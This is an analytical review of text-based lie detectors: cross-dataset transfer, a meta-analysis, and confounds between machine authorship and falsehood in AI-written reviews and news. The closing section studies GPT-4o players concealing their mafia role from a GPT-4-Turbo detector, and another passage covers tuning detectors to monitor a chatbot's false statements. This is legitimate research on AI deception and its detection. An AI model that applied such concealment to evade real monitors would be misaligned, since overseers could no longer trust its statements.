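Anyone who wants to apply a detector trained on human lies to an AI system should first test it on a second human dataset. That dataset may differ from the first in topic, motive for lying and labelling method, but its statements still come from people. A language model's output can differ in all these ways and also in the kind of author. If a detector fails on the second human dataset, there is little reason to expect it to work on AI text. Without that test, it would also be hard to tell whether a failure on AI text came from the model's style or from an unfamiliar topic.

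Good performance on a second dataset isn't conclusive either, because the two datasets can share a flaw. For example, the classifier trained on Chicago hotel reviews also worked on reviews from three other cities, but it may have been recognising paid workers' writing both times. The most informative test uses a dataset collected in a different way.

### Fourteen datasets in one format

Velutharambath and Klinger converted the 14 English datasets in UNIDECOR to a single format so that they could test detectors trained on one dataset on the others. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on each dataset separately. They tested each version on unseen parts of its own dataset and on the 13 others, which makes 196 combinations of training and test data.

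Their main measure was the F1 for deceptive texts, which depends heavily on the share of texts that are deceptive. The last column below therefore gives the F1 of a program that labels every text deceptive.

| Dataset | Texts | Deceptive | Average length in words and punctuation marks | F1 if everything is "deceptive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews traced from job posts | 118,125 | 14% | 172 | 0.25 |
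| Diplomacy messages | 17,289 | 5% | 25 | 0.10 |
| Mafiascum | 9,676 | 23% | 4,691 | 0.38 |
| One-sentence statements on any subject | 7,168 | 50% | 9 | 0.67 |
| Book reviews, 2018 | 3,104 | 50% | 177 | 0.67 |
| DecOp opinions | 2,500 | 50% | 66 | 0.67 |
| Chicago hotel reviews | 1,600 | 50% | 171 | 0.67 |
| Boulder hotel and electronics reviews | 1,492 | 30% or 70% | 117 | 0.46 or 0.82 |
| Opinion essays from the US and India | 1,200 | 50% | 80 | 0.67 |
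| Stories from a radio quiz, "Bluff the Listener" | 753 | 67% | 242 | 0.80 |
| Box of Lies | 501 | 80% | 12 | 0.89 |
| Interviews about liked and disliked people | 320 | 50% | 132 | 0.67 |
| Book reviews, 2014 | 236 | 50% | 145 | 0.67 |
| Court testimony | 121 | 50% | 80 | 0.67 |

On most datasets, RoBERTa did better when trained on that dataset than when trained on other data. The exceptions were the interviews, the court testimony and the one-sentence statements, where training on other data worked about as well or slightly better. These exceptions are weak evidence of transfer. The court dataset, for example, has few texts for a detector to learn from.

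The lowest scores were on Mafiascum and Diplomacy, both with an F1 of zero. RoBERTa's accuracy on them was 77% and 95%, which matches the share of truthful texts in each, so it had apparently learned to label every text truthful. Velutharambath and Klinger attribute this to the rarity of lies in Diplomacy and the length of the Mafiascum documents. They also used default settings throughout, and other researchers have done better on both datasets with methods designed for them. The zeros therefore reflect failed training more than failed transfer, since a detector that labels every text truthful has learned nothing about lies that could transfer to another dataset.

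Scores on Box of Lies were very high for the opposite reason, since four-fifths of its statements are deceptive. *Automated Deception Detection from Videos* describes the same problem with a model that used video. When trained on the interviews, the model seemed to transfer well to Box of Lies but did no better than a trivial classifier.

### The best pair may be no better than guessing

Velutharambath and Klinger's main example of successful transfer is between two sets of reviews. RoBERTa scored 0.76 on the Boulder reviews after training on the Chicago hotel reviews, and 0.66 in the other direction. A program that called every hotel review fake would score 0.67, just above RoBERTa's 0.66.

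Whether the first score is any better depends on how many of the Boulder reviews are deceptive, which the paper reports inconsistently. Its table lists 451 deceptive reviews and 1,041 truthful ones, while its text reverses these numbers. The text's version seems more plausible, because the paper calls the dataset balanced, and it has two kinds of deceptive reviews but only one kind of truthful review. If the text is right, 70% of the reviews are deceptive, and a program could score 0.76 by flagging 83% of them at random. If only 30% are deceptive, 0.76 is well above 0.46, the highest score that random flagging could reach.

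Mechanical Turk workers wrote all the Boulder reviews and all the fake reviews in the Chicago dataset. A classifier that had learned to recognise their writing instead of deception would call most of the Boulder reviews fake. If 70% of those reviews are fake, it would get a high F1. The published scores fit this explanation about as well as they fit real transfer.

Detectors also transferred relatively well between the two sets of book reviews and between the two sets of opinions. Velutharambath and Klinger measured how similar each pair of datasets was in its words and letter sequences, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The book reviews scored 0.87, the opinions 0.83, and the Chicago and Boulder reviews 0.89. Detectors therefore seem to transfer best to text that resembles their training data. They may have learned signs of lying specific to one kind of text, or only shortcuts that work on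 both datasets. Another problem is that the two sets of book reviews share 62 reviews, about a quarter of the smaller set, and the paper doesn't mention removing them before the test.

### Cues that changed direction

A detector trained on one dataset can actively mislead on another if a cue changes direction. Velutharambath and Klinger correlated word categories and readability scores with the labels in all 14 datasets, and list 18 measures that showed at least a weak relationship in three or more of them. Here are five of them, with positive numbers meaning that a cue goes with truth and negative ones that it goes with deception:

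| Cue | Strongest link to truth | Strongest link to deception |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.39 (book reviews) | −0.33 (Chicago hotel reviews) |
| Number of words | 0.25 (DecOp opinions) | −0.21 (radio quiz) |
| Words about thinking | 0.17 (radio quiz) | −0.28 (court testimony) |
| "You" | 0.17 (radio quiz) | −0.23 (book reviews) |
| "He" and "she" | 0.04 (Amazon reviews traced from job posts) | −0.18 (court testimony) |

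"He" and "she" came closest to a consistent correlation with deception. They were more common in deceptive text in most of the 14 datasets and never clearly more common in truthful text. But even the strongest of these correlations accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the labels, and third-person pronouns were a sign of truth in Newman's formula. On Mafiascum, none of the 18 measures had a correlation above 0.04 in either direction.

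The cues differ even between the two sets of book reviews. In one, "I", verbs and function words such as "the" and "of" are associated with truth, while long words and analytical language are associated with deception. In the other, all five lean the opposite way. The sets use different labelling methods, and the 2018 set mixes Amazon reviews with ones from paid writers, which may explain some of the reversals. If so, changing how researchers gather reviews can reverse a cue even when the product and the language stay the same.

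*Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021) reports more encouraging results for some cues. In almost all of its datasets, which are in several languages, the past tense was associated with truth and the present tense with deception, perhaps because honest writers are recalling something that happened. Longer texts were also usually more truthful. The radio quiz was an exception to both patterns, so they may hold mainly for reviews and opinions. When the researchers combined the cues in logistic regressions, no cue contributed in every dataset.

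The study also compares American and Indian participants who wrote in English about the same three topics, following the same procedure. Fifteen cues differed significantly between true and false essays by the Americans, but only three did for the Indians. The Americans used "I" and similar words more when they were honest, while the Indians showed no such difference. UNIDECOR treats these essays as a single dataset, so its tests cannot show whether a detector trained on one group would work on the other.

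### Twenty-five years of results

Velutharambath and Klinger tested only RoBERTa, so their results could reflect that model's weaknesses. A 2026 meta-analysis by Loconte and colleagues covers many more methods. They found 289 reports describing 6,136 classifiers and pooled the 3,653 that had enough information, which came from 161 reports and 97 datasets. After adjusting for unequal numbers of lies and truths, they estimated an average accuracy of 74.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 71.2% to 77.4%.

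They then estimated how accuracy varied with study design, holding the other recorded features constant. Each prediction below is an average over the actual studies, including unbalanced ones, so most are above 74.4%.

| Feature of the study | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| **Ground truth** | |
| Clear, and anyone can verify it | 82.2% |
| Clear from the instructions, but nobody can verify each statement | 87.9% |
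| Inferred from a plausible sign, such as a court's decision | 77.0% |
| Inferred from an unreliable sign, such as people's impressions | 12.8% |
| **Source of the data** | |
| Offline experiment | 62.0% |
| Online experiment | 80.5% |
| Online comparison of groups without full random assignment | 84.7% |
| Real online material | 83.1% |
| **Type of model** | |
| Logistic regression and similar methods | 79.9% |
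| BERT and similar models | 83.4% |
| Large language models | 78.7% |
| **Test data** | |
| Other parts of the same dataset (cross-validation) | 81.1% |
| A different dataset | 76.4% |

The type of model made little difference, while the source of the data and the quality of the labels seemed to matter much more. Only 12.46% of reports used ground truth that anyone could verify. Fake reviews were the subject of 41.5% of reports, and a quarter of all reports used the Chicago hotel dataset. Loconte and colleagues acknowledge that this dataset may exaggerate accuracy. (They also write that they excluded research on fake reviews, which their own tables contradict.)

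The hotel reviews may have affected other results in the table. The online comparisons without full random assignment had the highest predicted accuracy of the four sources shown, at 84.7%, and their median dataset has 1,600 statements, the same number as the hotel collection. If many of these studies used the hotel reviews, that accuracy partly reflects how easy it is to distinguish Mechanical Turk workers from travellers. Another 24 of the 289 reports were about email and text-message spam, which a program can often recognise as advertising without judging whether anyone is lying.

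### What the accuracy ceiling rests on

Loconte and colleagues conclude that accuracy in detecting lies from words seems to have a ceiling of 70% to 75%, which current research methods are unlikely to raise. Their two main arguments are that unrelated methods produce similar results and that 25 years of progress in computing have barely helped. In earlier meta-analyses, trained people who scored statements by hand for features such as the amount of detail were about 70% accurate. Interviews that make lying more mentally demanding reach about 71%. Among computational methods, embeddings, which represent the meaning of texts as lists of numbers, added only 1.5 percentage points over word categories and similar counts. BERT-type models added 3.5 points over simpler ones, and large language models were 1.2 points worse.

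These arguments establish how well classifiers typically perform, but a ceiling is the best performance possible. The researchers averaged every classifier in each report, including weak versions tested only for comparison. The interval of 71.2% to 77.4% is the uncertainty in that average. Individual results vary much more, and the variation reported in the paper suggests that about two-thirds of results on balanced data would fall between 54% and 88%. An accuracy of 85% would therefore be unremarkable, though a classifier might reach it by using a shortcut in the data.

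The agreement with manual methods is also less impressive than it looks, because studies of interviews and studies of hotel reviews involve different lies, people and opportunities to check facts. Their averages could be similar by coincidence, or because flaws in the data raise some results and difficult tasks lower others.

The evidence on large language models is also thin. It comes from 12 reports, in which researchers mostly prompted the models without training them on examples of lies. The literature search covered work up to the end of 2025, so it excludes the stronger models released since then.

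For a general-purpose detector, though, 70% may be too optimistic. Velutharambath and colleagues tested detectors on sincere and insincere arguments written by the same people, which removes many of the usual shortcuts, and got results close to chance. If shortcuts in the hotel dataset and others like it account for much of the 74.4%, a detector that responded only to deception might do considerably worse.

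### Effects that the analysis could not separate

The strangest figure in the meta-analysis is the 12.8% accuracy for labels inferred from unreliable signs. With only two possible answers, a detector this inaccurate would be right 87.2% of the time if it reversed every answer. Loconte and colleagues suggest that poor labels blur the difference between truth and deception, but random label errors would push accuracy on balanced data towards 50%, not far below it.

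The more likely cause is that the effect of the labels is confounded with the effect of the source. Almost all the studies with this kind of label used real online material, so the analysis had hardly any other studies with which to separate the two effects. It may have overstated the benefit of one and the harm of the other. Loconte and colleagues acknowledge this confounding in a note to the figure, but their main text still describes a loss of 69.4 percentage points.

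The same problem may affect the more believable estimates. When the researchers added the features of each study to the model, the unexplained variation between datasets rose from 0.29 to 2.73 on the scale they used, although adding features should normally reduce it. This suggests that the model had trouble separating the effects of the features from those of the individual datasets. For example, the model predicted an accuracy of 62.0% for offline experiments, with an interval from 45.4% to 75.6%. Loconte and colleagues think online studies may do better because they provide more training data. That is reasonable, since the median offline experiment had 277 statements and the median online one had 1,031. But online studies may also contain more shortcuts, and the analysis cannot show how much each explanation contributes.

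### Why the average loss looks small

Testing on a different dataset lowered predicted accuracy by 4.7 percentage points. That drop seems small next to UNIDECOR's results and is much smaller than the drop from 79% to 56% that Loconte and Kleinberg found on partly true accounts. Several differences in method could explain why the drops differ.

The meta-analysis mostly compares different classifiers with one another. To measure the loss of accuracy directly, researchers would test the same detector on its own dataset and then on another. Loconte and colleagues instead compared 821 results from tests on a different dataset with cross-validation results, many of them from other studies, and adjusted for the features they had recorded. If the detectors tested on a different dataset were better to begin with, the comparison would understate the loss.

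Researchers also choose which transfers to attempt. Someone with a detector of fake hotel reviews is more likely to try it on restaurant reviews than on court testimony, and the 821 results come from only 30 reports. Velutharambath and Klinger tried every combination, including many that seemed unlikely to work.

The meta-analysis also measures accuracy, which can stay high when a detector fails on a dataset with few lies. A detector that called everything truthful, as RoBERTa did on Diplomacy, would be about 86% accurate on the Amazon reviews traced from job posts. Loconte and colleagues adjusted for the average effect of unequal numbers of truths and lies, but that adjustment cannot show whether a particular detector found any lies.

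Finally, a detector that is 58% accurate on its own balanced dataset can fall by only eight points before it reaches chance, while the best hotel classifiers could fall by about 40. The average drop across both kinds can therefore be small even if the high-scoring detectors lose most of their advantage over chance. Loconte and colleagues themselves cite research in which a model that could detect false opinions failed completely on false statements about people's intentions.

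### Training on everything at once

As a remedy, Loconte and colleagues propose combining the available datasets into one large multilingual collection and training a "foundation model of deception" on it. Cues that appear in many kinds of lies would then be more useful to the model than cues that work only for Chicago hotels. Other researchers could adapt the model to their own tasks.

This could work if lies in different settings have something in common that simple word counts miss. The correlations in UNIDECOR show little sign of this, though a language model can use combinations of words that such correlations don't capture. Pooling also lets a model guess whether a text is deceptive by recognising its source, since 80% of the statements in Box of Lies are deceptive but only 5% of those in Diplomacy are. Researchers would need to balance lies and truths within each source and test the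 model on sources it hasn't seen. They would also need to balance the sizes of the sources, since 72% of the texts in UNIDECOR are from the Amazon reviews traced from job posts.

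## Machine-written reviews and news, and detectors that recognise the author

Since 2023, several teams have built datasets that combine hotel reviews and news articles written by ChatGPT with human-written ones. Most of these datasets label every machine-written text as fake, so a detector can do well on them by recognising machine writing. The authorship confound is the error of mistaking a detector's response to human or machine style for a response to deception.

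### A rule that ignores lying

Suppose a training set contains 500 true texts by people, 250 false texts by people and 250 false texts by a language model. A detector could follow a single rule and flag every text by the model as false.

| Group | Texts | Flagged | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, by people | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| False, by people | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| False, by the model | 250 | 250 | 250 |
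| All | 1,000 | 250 | 750 |

The rule classifies 75% of the texts correctly and has an AUROC of 0.75. Its precision is perfect because every text it flags is false. On these figures, it looks like a cautious detector that misses half of the lies but is reliable when it flags a text.

If the language model wrote 1,000 new texts, half of them true, the rule would flag them all. Its accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing, and all 500 true texts would be false alarms. The rule would flag no new texts written by people.

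Ordinary training can easily produce something like this rule. Suppose there is also a real cue to lying, and a detector using it would be right about 65% of the texts in every group. That detector would score ten points lower on the training set than the authorship rule, so training that rewards accuracy will favour authorship. Real detectors can use both kinds of evidence, so they can depend on authorship to varying degrees.

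### ChatGPT's hotel reviews

Giorgi, Markowitz and colleagues (2023), in *I Slept Like a Baby*, started with the positive Chicago reviews from Ott and colleagues, 400 truthful and 400 fake. They added 400 from ChatGPT, 20 for each of the same 20 hotels. Each prompt named a hotel and asked for a positive review of 120 words. The researchers set ChatGPT to penalise repeated words, to make the reviews more varied.

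They then used existing programs, mostly trained on social media posts, to estimate 13 human traits from each review. Eight of these were the writer's age, gender, empathy and five dimensions of personality. The other five were patterns of everyday language that earlier researchers had found in Facebook posts. A logistic regression used the estimates to tell the groups apart.

| Groups compared | AUROC |
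|---|---|
| ChatGPT's reviews and truthful human reviews | 0.966 |
| ChatGPT's reviews and fake human reviews | 0.925 |
| Truthful and fake human reviews | 0.678 |

Giorgi and colleagues present the AUROC of 0.966 as a result about telling truthful from deceptive language. But the classifier did almost as well at telling ChatGPT's reviews from fake human ones. Both groups were invented, so a difference in truthfulness can't explain that result. When people wrote both groups, the AUROC fell to 0.678. The classifier therefore seems to have reached 0.966 mostly by recognising ChatGPT's writing.

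ChatGPT's reviews were easy to recognise because they were so alike. Nearly all of them read as if similar people had written them, people more open and emotionally stable than the average human reviewer. The human reviews, both true and fake, varied much more.

One result does suggest that human and machine fakes have something in common. On most of the traits, ChatGPT's reviews were closer to the fake human reviews than to the truthful ones. (Giorgi and colleagues count 11 of the 13 traits, but the distances in their table support at most ten.) The researchers suggest that deceptive text may differ from truthful text regardless of who or what wrote it, which would help a detector trained on human writing. However, ChatGPT and the paid workers were both told to praise a named hotel, while the travellers chose to write their reviews. Similar instructions could produce similar text even if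 invention itself had no effect on it.

Markowitz, Hancock and Bailenson (2023), in *Linguistic Markers of AI-Generated Text Versus Human-Generated Text*, compared ChatGPT's writing with people's in 1,200 hotel reviews and 900 news headlines. ChatGPT's text was more emotional, more descriptive and harder to read. It was also more analytic, meaning roughly that it used more articles and prepositions and fewer pronouns and adverbs. Classifiers distinguished the two with 66% to 86% accuracy.

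Ignat, Xu and Mihalcea (2024) made similar comparisons on a larger scale in *MAiDE-up*. They collected 10,000 reviews from Booking.com in ten languages and had GPT-4 write another 10,000. They prompted GPT-4 to act as a well-travelled tourist and gave it real reviews as examples. In English, GPT-4's reviews were again more analytic, more descriptive and harder to read. GPT-4's reviews averaged 56 words and the real ones 49, but the real ones varied about twice as much in length. A detector could therefore classify some reviews correctly by treating very short and very long ones as human. Not every difference held across languages. In German, for example, GPT-4 used fewer adjectives than people did.

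GPT-4 also named cities such as Washington and Ankara more often than real guests did, just as people who wrote fake reviews overused "Chicago". GPT-4's prompts supplied the city, so here too the cue may come from the task rather than from making up a review. The word "Booking" was typical of real reviews, probably because it is part of the website's name.

MAiDE-up contains no fake reviews written by humans. A rule that labels every machine-written review fake and every human-written review real would therefore score 100% on it.

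### Whether a machine's review is always deceptive

Giorgi et al. and Markowitz et al. both call machine-written hotel reviews "inherently deceptive" because a language model cannot stay in a hotel. In one review, ChatGPT called the bed comfortable and wrote, "I slept like a baby every night." A reader who took this for a guest's report would be misled.

That sentence is certainly false, but deception requires an attempt to make someone believe it. The researchers asked for the review and knew where it came from, so it misled nobody. If someone posted it online as a guest's experience, that person would be the deceiver. Much of the review might also be true, since it describes the room as spacious and clean, and the room may be both.

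Nikita Soni, one of the researchers, gives another reason in Stony Brook University's *Can you tell which of these two reviews was written by a person?* She argues that ChatGPT's reviews will be deceptive because it learned from hotel reviews that may be untrue. This argument is weaker because a model that learned from some false reviews can still produce true statements.

Machine-written reviews can also be truthful. A guest who struggles to write in English might give ChatGPT honest notes about a real stay and ask it to turn them into a review. The result would have ChatGPT's style, but every claim in it could be true. None of the three studies includes reviews like this, so no analysis of their data can separate the effect of machine authorship from the effect of falsehood. Extrapolating from the human reviews would require assuming that falsehood changes machine text in the same way as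 human text, which is what a test of transfer is supposed to find out. Giorgi and colleagues call for studies of honest and dishonest texts from both people and machines.

In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked people to tell real product reviews from machine-written ones. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. They were too suspicious of positive reviews and easily fooled by fake negative ones. Language models did no better and tended to classify reviews as real.

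These results don't contradict the high scores on hotel reviews, because those classifiers were trained on labelled examples of machine text. But even a perfect score in Meng's experiment would show only that a judge could recognise machine-written text. Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites need to verify purchases. That would help against both human and machine fakes, because it doesn't depend on style.

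### True and false sentences from one news model

News makes it easier to separate authorship from falsehood, because a machine-written news story can be true. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020) used Grover, a news-writing language model with its own detector of machine text. They gave Grover CNN articles with a question about each, and it generated one-sentence answers. They discarded the 29% of answers that made no sense and checked the rest against the article and outside knowledge. They counted an answer as fake if it contained at least one false statement.

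The true and false answers therefore came from the same model and the same kind of prompt. The researchers retrained Grover's detector for this task and several others.

| What the detector had to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole articles by people and by a machine | 94% |
| Human articles with and without one machine-written sentence at the end | 95% |
| Human and machine answers to questions | 83% |
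| True and false machine answers | 71% |
| Human articles with and without ten altered negations | 65% |
| Human articles with and without two altered negations | 53% |

The detector could find a single machine-written sentence in a human article, but it was much worse at judging whether a machine-written sentence was true. Its 71% accuracy at judging truth is partly due to length, because a longer answer has more room for a false statement. A classifier that used only length reached 56%, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. On answers of up to ten words, the detector's accuracy fell to 62%.

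Two volunteers tried the same task. One had only the text and scored an F1 of 0.68, slightly below the detector's 0.71. The other could look up facts and scored 0.84.

For the tests with altered negations, the researchers added or deleted "not" or "no" in New York Times articles. These edits barely changed the style, so the detector had little evidence to use. Some of the labels may also be wrong, because among the altered articles that people had accepted as real, the researchers found that the added negation had changed the meaning in only 60% of cases.

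Schuster and colleagues conclude that people write differently when they deceive, while language models write in the same style whatever the motive. Alex Reinhart, lead author of a later Carnegie Mellon University study of human and machine text, similarly says in Johndrow's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?* that people adapt their writing to the situation.

But the conclusion about motive goes beyond the evidence. Grover's false answers were mistakes, and the malicious user in the study was a hypothetical person who kept them and threw away the true answers. There is little reason to expect a model's mistakes to read differently from its correct answers. A model instructed to mislead might write differently, but this experiment didn't test one.

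### Detectors that flagged true news

For *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023), Su, Zhuo and colleagues took human-written fake articles from two collections, PolitiFact and GossipCop, and asked ChatGPT to fabricate a story from the title and description of each. This method was meant to make the machine-written fakes resemble the human ones. The machine-written fakes based on PolitiFact scored 72.5% on a similarity scale from 0% to 100%, compared with 3.1% when ChatGPT was simply asked for a fake news article. The researchers called the expanded collections PolitiFact++ and GossipCop++.

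PolitiFact++ has 194 true human articles, 97 false human articles and 97 false machine articles, the same proportions as the worked example. The researchers tested ten detectors based on BERT and similar models. They all caught at least 99% of the machine fakes, but only 30% to 68% of the human ones. Seven of the ten were less accurate overall than the authorship rule, which scores 75%. A logistic regression on style features came close to the rule on GossipCop++, with an accuracy of 74%. It caught 96% of the machine fakes but only 47% of the human ones.

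These results alone don't prove that the detectors relied on authorship, because ChatGPT's fakes might have been more obvious. To check this, Su and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase true articles. Two of the researchers rated the paraphrases about as readable and believable as the originals. The table below shows the share of each group of GossipCop++ articles that two of the detectors flagged as fake, with the authorship rule for comparison. ALBERT is a smaller relative of BERT.

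| Detector | True, human | False, human | True, machine | False, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship rule | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa (large version) | 19% | 78% | 76% | 99.9% |
| ALBERT (large version) | 7% | 56% | 42% | 99% |
| RoBERTa, after retraining | not reported | 84% | 9% | not reported |

Before retraining, RoBERTa flagged 19% of true articles written by humans but 76% of ChatGPT's paraphrases of true articles. Since a paraphrase keeps the facts, the difference must come mainly from the wording.

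The detectors did not judge by authorship alone, because they flagged false machine-written articles even more often than true ones. This gap could partly reflect sensitivity to falsehood, but it may also reflect how the articles were produced. ChatGPT invented the false articles from a title and a description, and produced the true ones by rewording a complete article.

To fix this, Su and colleagues added paraphrased true articles to the training data. RoBERTa then flagged 9% of true machine-written articles, down from 76%, and caught 84% of false human-written articles, up from 78%. The other detectors improved similarly, except that the smaller version of RoBERTa caught three percentage points fewer false human-written articles on PolitiFact++.

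Retraining clearly reduced the false alarms on true machine text, but it is less clear that the detectors became better at recognising fake news. Both published improvements would also appear if the detectors had only become more likely to label human articles fake and machine articles true. They would then also flag more true human articles and miss more false machine articles, but the paper doesn't report results for either group after retraining.

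The researchers also tried removing style features that differed between human and machine fakes. On GossipCop++, the logistic regression then caught 54% of human fakes instead of 47%, but it caught 87% of machine fakes instead of 96% and correctly labelled 72% of the true human articles as true instead of 77%. Its measured accuracy fell from 74% to 71% overall because the removed features had been a shortcut that worked on this dataset.

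Machine authorship could be a legitimate warning sign for news if machine-written articles are more often false, but it becomes weaker evidence as honest publishers adopt the same tools. Su and colleagues cite research which found that, from January 2022 to April 2023, machine-written articles increased by 79% on mainstream websites and 342% on misinformation sites. According to the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, data from Common Crawl, an archive of the web, suggest that AI now writes a narrow majority of new web articles. If machines wrote 500 of 1,000 articles, and 5% of human and machine articles alike were false, a detector that flagged every machine-written article would catch 25 false articles, miss the other 25 and raise 475 false alarms.

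### Why machine text can also look honest

The bias can also run the other way. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* that machine rewording led a classifier trained only on human text to label human lies as truthful.

The difference in training data helps to explain why the two results are opposite. Su's detectors learned from data in which every machine text was fake, so ChatGPT's style became a sign of falsehood. A detector trained only on human text scores a machine text by the cues that separated honest people from liars in its training data, so the result depends on which group the machine's style resembles.

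The studies of reviews found, for example, that machine text contained more analytic language than human text. Analytic language is associated with deception in one of UNIDECOR's two sets of book reviews and with truth in the other. Other things equal, a detector trained on the first set would be more likely to call machine text deceptive, and a detector trained on the second would be more likely to call it truthful, regardless of whether the text was true.

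Many other signs of machine authorship have no obvious connection with honesty. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) lists several from earlier research. ChatGPT's answers tend to be long, formal, well organised and on topic, while people wander off the subject, make typing errors and leave stray blank lines. If the liars in a human dataset wrote in a hurry and the honest people took their time, a detector could learn to associate tidy writing with truth and then classify tidy machine lies as honest.

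The share of machine lies that a human-trained detector flags is therefore almost meaningless by itself. A detector that flags 80% of a model's lies may also flag 80% of its honest answers. If it flags only 5%, it may be responding to the model's polished style, even if the model's lies contain some of the cues found in human lies.

### A test with four groups of text

To separate deception from authorship, researchers need true and false texts from both people and machines. All four groups should cover the same subjects in texts of about the same length. Fornaciari and colleagues' experiment with book reviews showed how easily a classifier can rely on the subject, and Schuster's classifier did better than chance using length alone. Length was also the strongest cue in the Mafiascum posts, so if language models write longer messages than people when playing Mafia, a detector could mistake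 the extra length for a sign of deception.

Each author, human or machine, should ideally supply both true and false texts. The news articles of Jayson Blair, a former New York Times journalist who fabricated some of his stories, meet this condition. According to an article from the University of Oslo, researchers at the University of Birmingham compared his true articles with his false ones and found that he tended to tell the truth in the past tense and lie in the present tense. Because Blair wrote both sets, a difference between authors cannot explain this result, though other journalists may not share his habits.

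For hotel reviews, researchers could ask guests for honest notes on a real stay and invented notes on one that never happened. The guests and a language model would each write up both sets. Because the model would receive the true and false notes in the same form, a detector could not succeed by distinguishing text the model invented from text it paraphrased, as it might have in Su's study.

This would test whether a detector recognises a person's lie after a machine has rewritten it. To test for lies by the model, researchers would need false texts that it produced when instructed or given an incentive to mislead, and true texts from a comparable task with no such instruction or incentive. The labels also have to reflect intent. In *The language of fake news*, Grieve and Woodfield define fake news as news that is meant to deceive, so an honest reporter's mistake doesn't count, and neither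 do Grover's wrong answers.

Researchers should then apply the same threshold to all four groups and report the share of each that the detector flags. Two differences are especially useful:

response to falsehood = share of false machine texts flagged − share of true machine texts flagged

response to authorship = share of true machine texts flagged − share of true human texts flagged

Before retraining, RoBERTa's response to falsehood was 24 percentage points and its response to authorship was 57. ALBERT's were 57 and 35. ALBERT therefore separated true and false machine articles much better than RoBERTa, although some of that difference may come from how ChatGPT produced the articles. A single accuracy figure for all the texts would hide this contrast.

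A detector that responds strongly to authorship can still be useful on machine text. Suppose it gives true human texts a score of 0.2, false human texts 0.5, true machine texts 0.6 and false machine texts 0.9. A threshold of 0.4, which separates the true human texts from the false ones, would wrongly flag every true machine text, but a threshold of 0.75 would separate the true machine texts from the false ones. Someone who monitors a chatbot already knows that a machine wrote the answers, and can choose the threshold using examples of the chatbot's true and false statements.

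For this reason, researchers should also report the AUROC for machine texts alone. It would be 1.0 for this imaginary detector and 0.5 for the authorship rule, although both flag every machine text at the original threshold.

Each group also needs enough texts to measure its error rate precisely. With 97 texts, as in PolitiFact++, the error rate is uncertain by up to about ten percentage points in either direction, and reducing this to five points takes nearly 400 texts. At least some of the machine texts should come from a model that supplied none of the training data, since a detector may otherwise learn the style of a single model. Su and colleagues used only ChatGPT, so their retrained detectors may have become fairer to its texts but not to those of other models.

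## Mafia and Werewolf played by language models

Language models can play Mafia by the same rules as people, so a model in the mafia has the same reason as a person to hide its role. Researchers have used such games to study whether models hide their roles better than people do, and which words in a model's speech are associated with the deceiver's role.

### Thirty-five machine games and 28 human ones

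In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis compared 35 games between copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o with 28 human games from Ibraheem and colleagues' collection. They had dropped another 16 human games because players had not voted or had run into technical problems. The GPT-4o games followed the human rules, including two and a half minutes of discussion each day, and each had ten players, two of them mafia. Each copy of GPT-4o repeatedly chose whether to send a message or wait, so the players could interrupt and answer one another as people do.

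Their detector was another OpenAI model, GPT-4-Turbo. It read each transcript up to the end of the first day, then up to the end of the second, and so on, each time predicting which two players were mafia. This produced 111 predictions for games played by language models and 87 for games played by humans. The researchers removed the announcements that reveal an executed player's role.

| Result | GPT-4o games | Human games |
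|---|---|---|
| Named at least one mafia member | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| Guessing would name at least one | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Named both | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Guessing would name both | 2.2% | 2.6% |

The detector identified the mafia less often when language models played the role than when people did, and Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people in this setting. There is too little data to support that conclusion. The gap in the first row is about six percentage points, and its standard error, a measure of how much such a gap varies by chance, is about seven points. The real uncertainty is larger, because this standard error treats every reading as if it came from a different game, when each game supplied up to four readings that share much of their text. Researchers would need nearly 1,000 independent transcripts of each kind to detect a gap of this size reliably.

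The daily figures weaken the conclusion further. Here is how often the detector named at least one mafia member:

| Transcript up to the end of | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 11 of 35 (31%) | 13 of 28 (46%) |
| Day 2 | 18 of 35 (51%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |
| Day 3 | 22 of 32 (69%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Day 4 | 7 of 9 (78%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |

Most of the gap comes from day 1, when the detector did slightly worse than guessing on the machine games. Over the later days combined, it succeeded on 62% of machine transcripts and 64% of human ones. That difference is no bigger than the advantage guessing has in the human games, which had slightly fewer players. On day 4 the machine mafia were easier to find than the human mafia, although the paper's abstract calls the result consistent regardless of the day. (With 17 games left by then, day 4 is weak evidence in either direction.)

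### What else could hide a machine mafia

In the transcripts, GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words, compared with six for the human players. The models also sent more messages, so a machine game contained roughly 29,500 words and a human game about 430. A detector could easily miss a telling remark in the longer transcripts.

Kao and colleagues replied that the detector became more accurate as the days went by and the transcripts grew. But each extra day also adds votes and deaths, and Yoo and Kim found that GPT-4 relied heavily on voting records when it judged human games. The votes could have raised accuracy even if the extra talk lowered it.

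The difference in length can also be made far smaller. The GPT-4o players were adapted from a design in *Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025), which used a small Llama model instructed to write one short, casual sentence at a time. The Llama model's messages averaged 11 words, compared with four for the people in the same games.

Detection also depends on the honest players. The detector must pick two of the ten players as mafia, so a mafia member can escape detection if a bystander looks guiltier. In one game between models, the detector wrongly named a bystander called Ronny, partly because he had suggested that other players were steering the conversation. All ten players were the same model, so they probably wrote more alike than ten people would. A low detection rate may therefore reflect how GPT-4o plays a bystander as much as how it lies. Both OpenAI models are also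 several generations old.

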